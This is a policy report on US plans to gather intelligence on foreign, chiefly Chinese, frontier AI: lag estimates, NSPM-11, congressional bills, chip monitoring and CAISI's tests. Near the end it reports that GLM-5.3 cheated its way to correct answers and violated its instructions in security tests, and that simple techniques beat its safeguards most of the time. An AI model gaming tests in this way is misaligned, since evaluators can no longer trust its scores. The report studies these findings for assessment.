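# Intelligence collection on foreign frontier AI programs in US policy proposals

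## Why foreign frontier AI became an intelligence target

Intelligence collection on foreign frontier AI programs means finding out for the US government what AI developers in other countries, most importantly China, can do now and will soon be able to do. America's AI Action Plan recommended such monitoring in July 2025, and a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered it in June 2026, but the argument for it predates both documents.

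Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems that qualify change every few months. Collection is the gathering of information for intelligence purposes, such as photographing a new data center from a satellite. Assessment is the judgment that analysts draw from that information, with a stated level of confidence. For example, they might judge that the data center's owner will probably train a much larger model there within a year, and they could be wrong even if the photograph is clear. The intelligence community (IC), the 18 US agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, does both collection and assessment.

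Intelligence collectors draw on four main kinds of source. Human sources are people with access, such as an engineer who reports on her laboratory's work. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and data. Imagery, mostly from satellites, shows buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Open sources are anything the public can read or buy, including papers, job advertisements, the Chinese-language press and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them.

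Collecting intelligence on foreign AI programs gets confused with counterintelligence, the agencies' own use of AI, and treaty verification. Counterintelligence protects American AI companies from foreign spies. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood's (2026) testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, deals mostly with counterintelligence. It discusses Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing more than two thousand pages of trade secrets. When agencies use AI themselves, to translate intercepts for instance, the AI is a tool for their work. Verification checks compliance with a treaty, so it requires an agreement. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) have suggested that the United States and China might agree to keep AI systems reasoning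 in human language. Checking that China kept such a promise would be verification, and China would have accepted the check in advance, whereas intelligence collection does not require consent.

### The early advocates

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang used to manage the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material. They were at Georgetown University by December 2023, when the Senate was holding a series of forums on AI. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) told senators that nobody outside China had a "robust, dedicated effort" to follow Chinese science and technology. They described the intelligence community's and think tanks' products on the subject as "short-term, sporadic, and forgotten days after they are published".

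They called the result a "calibration problem". How fast the United States should develop AI, and at what risk, depends partly on how fast China is moving, which Washington could not track. They also worried about China's funding of routes to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) that need little data and do not rely on large language models. These routes had mostly escaped scrutiny.

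To remedy this, they proposed a national center that would work from open sources. They estimated that "probably fewer than 100" US analysts had both the language and the technical training, against some 100,000 people in China who monitor foreign science. The comparison is rough, because the first number is a guess and the second counts a whole state information system that dates from 1956. They also cited a figure that circulates in both countries, that open sources supply 85 percent of scientific and technical intelligence, and said that classified sources contribute relatively little. They reported that congressional committees had liked the idea of a center but could not settle who should own it.

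*Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, to the incoming Trump administration, followed with a broader request. Its first objective was to make "the collection and analysis of foreign technology capabilities and economic threats" a top priority. It proposed placing some of these subjects in Tier 1 or Tier 2 of the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks the intelligence agencies' targets. It also called for regular net assessments, which compare American capabilities with a rival's. AI was one of several technologies covered, and the stated aims included slowing adversaries' progress as well as understanding it.

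### The argument from surprise

Advocates argue that a foreign developer could reach a capability that matters for security before US officials know of it. They say that warning would let officials act, but that companies and public sources alone will not provide it. They conclude that foreign frontier AI deserves priority over other intelligence targets.

There is already evidence that a foreign developer could reach such a capability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one out of ten attempts. But they could test it because Moonshot had released it. The worrying case is a model that a developer keeps in-house or gives to the armed forces first. Advocates infer that risk from China's ambitions and give no example of it.

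Oliver Guest, a researcher at IAPS, wrote of the Action Plan that more warning would let US leaders better plan their responses to foreign AI development. Hannas and Chang thought it could inform decisions about pace, when to approach a rival who is taking risks, and control of intellectual property. Software owners could also use it to patch their systems before a capable hacking model spread. All of this takes months, so a warning that arrives a week before release is of little use. Slowing a rival down requires different information, such as which intermediaries supply its chips rather than how well its model reasons.

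Advocates weaken their own case that public sources are not enough. Hannas and Chang held that most of the information is already public. The Special Competitive Studies Project conceded that outside researchers were ahead of the intelligence community on a growing range of subjects, including Chinese chip production, and that clandestine collection on many of these questions was lacking. Both positions support the claim that public sources are not enough on their own, but only in the sense that someone in government has to read them. The better argument for secret methods is that some facts are never published, such as the performance of an unreleased model or the number of smuggled chips.

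American companies hold some of the facts about foreign AI programs. According to Mahmood, Anthropic reported that Chinese firms had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The firms were doing this for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company targeted this way learns something about its rivals' methods that satellites cannot show.

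The case for making foreign AI a collection priority is the least developed part of the argument. Analysts and satellites are scarce, so ranking AI higher means ranking something else lower. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposed leaving subjects such as the politics of small states and migration flows to open-source staff, which would free other collectors for hard targets. This is sensible, but it does not settle whether the next Chinese-speaking officer should work on AI laboratories or on the Chinese navy.

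### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less than American ones. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model from 2023. R1 was strong despite needing comparatively few chips, which challenged the assumption of many people in Washington that a chip shortage would hold China back.

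*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an early 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes the fullest case that this was an intelligence failure. It argues that "the signs were there, if one knew where to look", although senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Chinese media had run glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its pursuit of general AI and giving the floor area of a new office. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company repeatedly, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried its chatbot in the fall of 2024. Guest made the same observation in July 2025, writing that policymakers seemed "completely caught off guard" although open sources had remarked on the company's importance months before.

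The article also recommends net assessments and a higher collection priority. Its wording often matches the January memo almost sentence for sentence, so the two count as a single source. The memo predates Trump's inauguration, so the program already existed when DeepSeek became its best example.

The failure to anticipate DeepSeek only partly supports the case for more spying. The company's existence and ambition were public, and governments missed them through inattention, which they can remedy by employing more people who read Chinese and understand machine learning. A diligent reader of the 2023 profiles of DeepSeek could have told a minister or a president to watch the company, but could not have told them that it would match OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 with a fraction of the usual computing. Before DeepSeek published its results, only a human source or an intercept could have revealed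 that.

Analysts may also have known and given a warning that never reached senior officials. The Cipher Brief article acknowledges that classification hides what the IC had seen, then infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. Their surprise is weak evidence for that. If the problem was that warnings did not reach them, more linguists or agents would not fix it.

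The case for open-source intelligence also looks stronger in hindsight. According to the article, analysts could have started from Hangzhou, which offered model developers computing vouchers worth up to 250 million yuan a year. But many firms operate in Hangzhou, and many start-ups get glowing profiles. Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers strong enough to disrupt the market, compared with three American leaders. A fair test of these signs would also count the companies that showed them but never became important.

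A second shock, eighteen months later, is harder to explain by inattention. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, people already knew of the company but had misjudged how advanced its AI was. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes a jolt to Silicon Valley and policymakers who "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

### How far behind Chinese models are

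Mahmood told the House committee in April 2026 that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind the United States. He took the figure from Epoch AI, which calculated it as the average gap from 2023 to December 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months over that period.

The lag between American and Chinese models can be calculated from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Since models are released at intervals and seldom have equal scores, the analyst has to choose how to compare them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 lists three options: use the nearest American model below the Chinese one, which overstates the lag; use the nearest above, which understates it; or fit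 smooth lines to both countries' results. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February, scored 141.6, and OpenAI's o3, from April, scored 146.8. The lag is five months measured from Claude and a little over three measured from o3.

Newer official figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, which is not an intelligence agency. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own paper had put the lag at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June 2026 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking skill it matched a model from February 2026, a lag of four months.

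Whether a foreign model leads or trails American models can depend on the skill tested. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that it "has effectively closed", with a US lead of 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June but called that a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. These figures clearly come from different scales. A small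 percentage also does not mean a short time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, on an index where the leaders already scored above 150, so a four-month lag amounted to a difference of about 5 percent.

The latest estimate in months, from a September 2026 Mozilla report, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Forecasts since then suggest that Chinese developers will fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a gap of up to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Moonshot expects its six-month interval between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad,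 according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

All the measured figures compare models that testers can access. They omit any Chinese model that nobody outside has seen, which is the case the argument from surprise depends on. They also omit what American companies have not yet released. CFR suggests that the real gap may be widening because those companies use AI to speed up their own development.

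A steady lag weakens the case for alarm in one respect. If Chinese models match American ones several months later, officials can use American models to see what is coming, without any spying. Mahmood thinks the lag is steady because Chinese developers distill American models, and that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce so regular a pattern. A range of four to 14 months is not very regular, though, and he acknowledges that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate. But if he is right, a developer that depends on copying is unlikely to take the lead, and the surprises worth looking for would come from other work, such as the low-data research that Hannas and Chang described.

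The notice also lasts only while American developers keep advancing. In their 1 December post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how far behind Chinese models would be if US companies slowed down to work on safety. The answer depends on how much Chinese capability is homegrown and how much comes from smuggled chips, distillation and espionage, and benchmark scores do not separate the two.

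## What the agencies are told to do

The White House sets the intelligence agencies' priorities, while Congress supplies money, creates offices and demands reports. On foreign AI programs, the White House has issued a recommendation and then an order. Congress has set up a Pentagon study committee and paid for tests of Chinese models, and its members have proposed many more measures.

### How a priority becomes collection

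The president approves a list of intelligence priorities, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) turns it into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks topics for each country or group of interest. When agencies divide up satellite time, linguists and case officers, they usually favor the request with the higher rank. The rankings are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether foreign AI has moved up since 2025.

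Agencies break an assigned topic into questions that someone can answer. Suppose officials want to know whether a Chinese company will train a much larger model next year. One agency might photograph the power substation beside the company's data center, another might look for messages about chip deliveries, and the CIA might try to recruit an employee who knows the training schedule. Analysts combine the answers with published papers and company announcements, write an assessment, and send it to officials cleared to read it. Those officials usually have more questions, which start the process again.

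### The recommendation of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) devotes one sentence to the subject. It calls for agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" if those projects could affect American security. The work is to be a collaboration between the IC, the Department of Energy (DOE), CAISI, the National Security Council (NSC), and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The NSC is where the president's senior officials coordinate security policy, and OSTP advises the president on science.

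The three verbs leave out analysis, which may not matter, since agencies analyze whatever they collect. The lack of a lead agency, a deadline and a budget matters more. With five partners and no lead, no official would be accountable if nothing happened. The plan also described its contents as policy recommendations, so the sentence did not oblige any agency to act.

The intelligence task appears under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", in a part of the plan about getting American companies and agencies to use more AI. This is an odd place for it, probably explained by the item just before it. That item recommends that the Defense Department, with the DNI's office, regularly update joint assessments of how widely the United States, its competitors and its adversaries' security establishments use AI tools. The two would adjust their own adoption of AI based on those assessments.

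These net assessments compare how militaries use AI, rather than how well each country develops it. A military that uses mediocre models throughout its forces could rank above one whose country has the best laboratory. The assessments would also miss a new model that a developer was keeping in-house, unless the armed forces were already using it.

### What DOE and CAISI can add

DOE's intelligence office is part of the IC. The department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge whether a model's answers would help someone build one. Most model testers lack the clearance to do that. President Biden's memorandum NSM-25, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), directed DOE to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks using restricted data, and to arrange the secure transfer of open-weight and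 proprietary models to its facilities. DOE could run the same tests on a Chinese open-weight model. President Trump has since rescinded NSM-25, though DOE may well have kept what it built.

CAISI's engineers test frontier models and deal regularly with the American companies that make them. CAISI can also publish its findings, so a bank's security staff could read its report that a Chinese model is good at hacking, whereas a classified assessment reaches only officials with clearance. The Action Plan separately told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

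CAISI can test only models it can run, so for unreleased models it would interpret the intelligence that others collect. If a human source reported a laboratory's internal test scores, for example, CAISI's engineers could work out what a model with those scores would be able to do.

### The order of June 2026

In section 4(e) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the DNI, in coordination with the IC's agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The agencies must carry out this order, but it is not a statute, and a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked NSM-25.

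The subject is also much wider than in the Action Plan, and the word "frontier" no longer appears. The DNI must cover the whole AI technology stack, from chips, servers and cloud services through data and models to finished applications. The DNI must also cover foreign uses of AI, and foreign AI governance and policies that threaten American security, the economy or strategic competitiveness. Read literally, this could include European regulation, because the wording is not limited to hostile countries and a rule that burdens American companies might affect competitiveness.

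Collecting intelligence on more than models makes sense because the supply of chips limits what a laboratory can train. But such a broad priority is weak, because a DNI could comply with it by putting every new analyst on chip smuggling and foreign regulation, while learning nothing about unreleased models.

Compliance would be hard to check because the White House set no deadline for the DNI's collection work and required no report on the results. It gave most of the tasks around section 4(e) a deadline of 90 or 120 days. NSM-25 had required the DNI's office and several departments to report to the president every year on what they had done under it.

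NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026. The annex could include details missing from section 4(e), such as a list of the most important laboratories. The public text may therefore understate what the agencies have to do.

CAISI has no role in section 4(e). The officials to whom Trump addressed the memorandum include the Secretary of Energy but not the Secretary of Commerce, and DOE's intelligence office takes part as a member of the IC. CAISI's share of the work therefore depends on the Action Plan and on funding from Congress.

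Another paragraph, on counterintelligence, gave the DNI, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Defense and Energy departments until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing American AI companies to protect the companies' technology, including from distillation. The partners may exchange threat intelligence, so the agencies could also learn what the companies know about foreign developers that copy their technology.

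NSM-25 had been more specific about the priorities framework, but for counterintelligence. Biden gave the NSC staff and the DNI's office 90 days to review the framework and recommend changes that would help identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. The public text, reproduced in full in *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, does not order agencies to track foreign developers' progress. The memorandum too had a classified annex, partly about adversaries' use of AI. The 90 days ended on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1.

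### Sharing with allies

Section 4(e) also requires the Secretary of State, in consultation with the DNI, to develop a strategy to engage allies and partners and to share findings from the DNI's analysis "as appropriate". Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan could act on these findings because they control their companies' exports of equipment that Chinese chip factories need.

Intelligence officers often have to remove details that would reveal a source before sharing a report with a foreign government, and the report's conclusions are less persuasive without that evidence. Findings about an ally's own AI regulation would be awkward to share at all. The White House set no deadline for the strategy and did not require the State Department to publish it, so a lack of news would not mean that nothing had happened.

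Allied governments appear to have published few comparable instructions to their agencies. Cooperation on testing is easier to find. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 together without either side revealing a secret source.

### What Congress has enacted

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to establish a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. The committee must meet at least once every three months.

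Most of the committee's duties concern how the Pentagon should adopt and control advanced AI. But it must also assess where adversaries' military use of AI is heading, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence", and develop options for defending against it. Section 1535 gives the committee no authority over collection, and neither the DNI nor the CIA has a seat, so the committee will depend largely on what the agencies choose to share about foreign programs. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

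In its fiscal 2026 appropriations, Congress gave NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, $10 million to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of Chinese frontier models and to estimate the gap between Chinese and American progress, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026). This is more concrete than the Action Plan's sentence because it names one agency, one task and a sum of money, but it does not fund any intelligence collection.

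### What members of Congress have proposed

The most detailed proposal exists in two versions. Representative Moylan and two colleagues introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (H.R. 6275) in the House in November 2025. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress within 180 days of enactment, and then every year for three years, on matters ranging from chip production to the training compute of China's leading models. The sponsors want the reports so that Congress can keep export controls, which the Commerce Department runs, up to date.

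The bill would require Commerce to consult the DNI but would not order any agency to collect intelligence. It would probably still create work for collectors, because Commerce would have to give priority to technologies likely to matter for future AI systems, "including those not yet deployed or publicly disclosed", and it could learn little about undisclosed ones from public sources.

The Senate version, Senators Husted and Warner's *China AI Power Report Act* (S. 5382), would make the State Department jointly responsible for the report and also send it to the intelligence committees. The two departments would have to reuse existing intelligence products and collection efforts as far as practicable. In both versions, the unclassified part of the report would include how many AI chips leading Chinese producers make, but the Senate version allows for protecting sources and methods.

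Neither version has got far. The House bill was still pending in June 2026, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's page *China AI Power Report Act (H.R.6275)*. That month Moylan also filed a House amendment to add the report requirement to the annual defense bill. The Senate version dates from 7 August, and the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action.

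The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), H.R. 6909, would give the DNI 180 days to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, the IC's most formal joint judgment, on Chinese AI systems. The estimate would cover embedded bias, training data and design, foreign influence operations, surveillance, and the risks as Chinese systems spread abroad. It would also recommend how the IC and allies should monitor harmful uses. The bill fits the argument from surprise less closely than its title suggests, because it has no item on how capable China's best models are or when they might overtake American ones. Representatives Vindman and Pfluger introduced it in December 2025, and the House referred it to its Intelligence Committee.

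Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer to covering frontier AI. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would set up an analytical cell to continuously monitor the progress of China and other adversaries in general and advanced AI for military and intelligence purposes. The cell would receive classified reporting from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the CIA, write an assessment at least once a year, and keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, including their key people, suppliers and likely timelines.

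Harrigan's text also addresses what collectors should look for, which the Action Plan and NSPM-11 leave open. The Pentagon would define tiers of general AI, based on abilities such as hacking, strategic deception and AI research, partly to guide intelligence collection. Agencies can turn a question like "Can this laboratory's model do most of the work of improving its successor?" into tasks, while "How advanced is Chinese AI?" is too vague for that. At least half of the technical staff working on general AI would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience, and staff would spend periods of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories. These rules would help with the shortage of technically trained analysts that Hannas and Chang described.

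Harrigan filed the amendment in June 2026, but filing does not put it in the bill, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate texts in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the Senate's version was still the one from its Armed Services Committee.

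A House appropriations draft from spring 2026 would require a State Department report on China's AI capabilities. According to The Star, it also provides for an initiative that would lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements". In early May, the draft still needed votes in the House Appropriations Committee and then in both chambers.

Section 709 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the DNI to give the president and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of American model weights, advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The same would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The assessment would mainly cover the buyer's country, including its export controls, its ties to China and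 any past leaks. The DNI would also have to consider how onward transfers would affect America's lead over China and Russia, which requires some estimate of their progress. Section 709 sets no minimum size for a license, so on a literal reading even a small sale of controlled chips would need its own assessment.

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent this bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved a separate bill in July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The two chambers would have to agree on one text before section 709 could become law.

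| Instrument | Legal force and latest known step | Responsible body | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommendation | IC, DOE, CAISI, NSC and OSTP, with no lead | Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| NSPM-11, section 4(e) | Presidential order, June 2026 | DNI; State Department for allies | Priority collection and analysis; a sharing strategy |
| FY2026 defense act, section 1535 | Law, December 2025 | Pentagon steering committee | One report, due 31 January 2027 |
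| FY2026 appropriations | Law | NIST | Tests of Chinese models; an estimate of the gap |
| H.R. 6275 | Bill, pending in the House in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Four yearly reports |
| S. 5382 | Bill, introduced in August 2026 | Commerce and State departments | Four yearly reports |
| H.R. 6909 | Bill, sent to committee in December 2025 | DNI | One National Intelligence Estimate |
| Harrigan amendment | Proposed amendment, June 2026 | Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Yearly classified assessments; a database |
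| House appropriations draft | Draft, May 2026 | State Department | Report on China's AI capabilities |
| S. 4615, section 709 | Bill, on the Senate calendar since May 2026 | DNI | Risk assessment before AI exports and agreements |

Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. This makes the annual defense bill attractive for proposals like Moylan's and Harrigan's, because Congress passes one every year.

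Yearly reports also suit chip production better than AI models. Chip factories take years to build, so a yearly count of their output stays useful for some time. But Chinese models now trail American ones by less than a year, so a yearly report on models could be out of date before the next report.

If several of the proposals passed, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the DNI would all ask the same small group of analysts for help. The Senate version of the China AI Power Report Act, unlike the House version, has a clause against duplicating work that other agencies have already done.

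## What can be found out, and how reliably

The proposed China AI Power Report Act is a good test of what intelligence could deliver, because it details what its sponsors want to know. The U.S. Senate version lists 16 subjects, from the yield of Chinese chip factories to the tasks that Chinese humanoid robots can perform, and some are much easier to observe than others.

| Subjects in the bill | Main sources | What could mislead an analyst |
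|---|---|---|
| Regulation, standards, research, public funding | Laws, papers, patents, budgets | Budgets that officials never spend; papers that omit a company's best methods |
| Production of chips and chipmaking equipment | Satellite images, trade records, purchased chips | Unknown yields; stockpiles |
| Data centers and total computing power | Satellite images, power data | Buildings without AI chips; smuggled chips; computing rented abroad |
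| Released models, applications and robots | Direct testing | Preparation for known tests; cheating; distillation |
| Unreleased models and training methods | Human sources, intercepts | Boasting; sources who know only part of the work |
| Intentions | Human sources, intercepts | Plans that change; deliberate deception |

The bill's item on AI models covers several of these rows. For each important Chinese model, the Commerce and State departments would have to report the number of parameters, how the developer acquired its chips, and how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model has processed worldwide. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the developer may be hiding how it acquired its chips. Even the developer doesn't know the worldwide token count for an open-weight model, because users run copies on their own machines.

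### Chips and data centers

Chip factories are hard to hide. Satellite images show when a company expands one, and the Dutch and Japanese governments can see from export licenses which machines their companies have sold to it. The number of working chips is harder to establish because it depends on the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month and fits 60 AI chips on each. At a yield of 30 percent it makes 180,000 working chips a month, and at 60 percent it makes 360,000, but the factory looks the same in satellite images either way. An agency would probably need a source inside the factory or a good count of the chips on sale to narrow the range.

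Even a correct production figure would not give China's total computing power, because Chinese developers also use smuggled American chips and rent computing abroad. The bill has separate items on both. Moonshot expects that it would release models less often without foreign computing, which suggests that rented chips matter a good deal.

Large data centers are fairly easy to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, Epoch AI has identified facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking for sites large enough to verify from public sources, so an intelligence agency should be able to find more.

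Small AI sites are harder to identify. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center holds AI chips or ordinary ones. They calculate that a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, while some 500 data centers worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. They expect that developers will be able to train one large model by linking 20 clusters of this size, with an acceptable loss of efficiency.

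*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in a hidden undersea data center, but only under demanding conditions. Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting the site during construction, by watching cable-laying ships and the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels.

These papers assume that a government has signed a treaty and is cheating on it. China has made no promise to limit its AI development, so its companies have much less reason to hide their data centers by scattering or sinking them. Concealment is more likely for a military project or a stock of smuggled chips.

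### Estimating the training compute of DeepSeek-V3

Analysts can sometimes calculate training compute from a developer's own publications. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stated that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore:

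6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get an answer 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, or about 10 billion seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives roughly 330 trillion operations per second per chip. Counting only the main training phase, which took 2.664 million hours, raises this to about 343 trillion. In theory an H800 can do almost 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and about twice that at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. Developers normally get well below the theoretical maximum, so the reported chip time is consistent with the number of operations.

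This check would catch only a gross understatement of the hours. If DeepSeek had used twice as many hours as it reported, each chip would have averaged about 165 trillion operations per second, which is also believable. If it had reported a tenth as many hours as it did, the implied speed would have exceeded what the chip can do. All the figures also come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but not the training tokens or the hours.

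Even accurate figures would omit most of what officials want to know. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It reported no serious interruptions in the final run, but earlier runs may have failed. The final run used 2,048 chips for less than two months, and the company may have owned many more chips.

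DeepSeek also said in the paper that it had trained V3 partly on reasoning from its R1 series, so an attentive reader would have known in December 2024 that the company was working on reasoning models.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has the main public role in testing released models. It also assesses the state of international competition and coordinates with the intelligence community on evaluation methods, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the office's new name.

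Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

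Test scores can exaggerate a model's skill if the model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions. The model also succeeded in multistage attacks in separate tests, so the cheating does not mean that it lacked hacking ability.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, to measure how far a model could get toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the older GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers warned that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was less certain than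 for other models because it depended on this one benchmark.

CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at only 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in its own assessment earlier that month. The model had not changed, so a difference of two or three points between reports may come from the test setup.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also illustrates how a public benchmark can mislead. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, which kept Z.ai from seeing the test questions. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

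The GPQA benchmark is now too easy to separate the best models, and developers may have trained on its questions, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below that of the older Opus 4.6 on a test Z.ai could not have seen. Analysts should therefore give unpublished tests much more weight.

Testers can also underestimate a model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI did not use a prompt format from Z.ai. A foreign developer does not have to explain how to get the best results from its model, and might prefer not to.

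CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. On nine benchmarks in five areas, CAISI found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to Digital Today.

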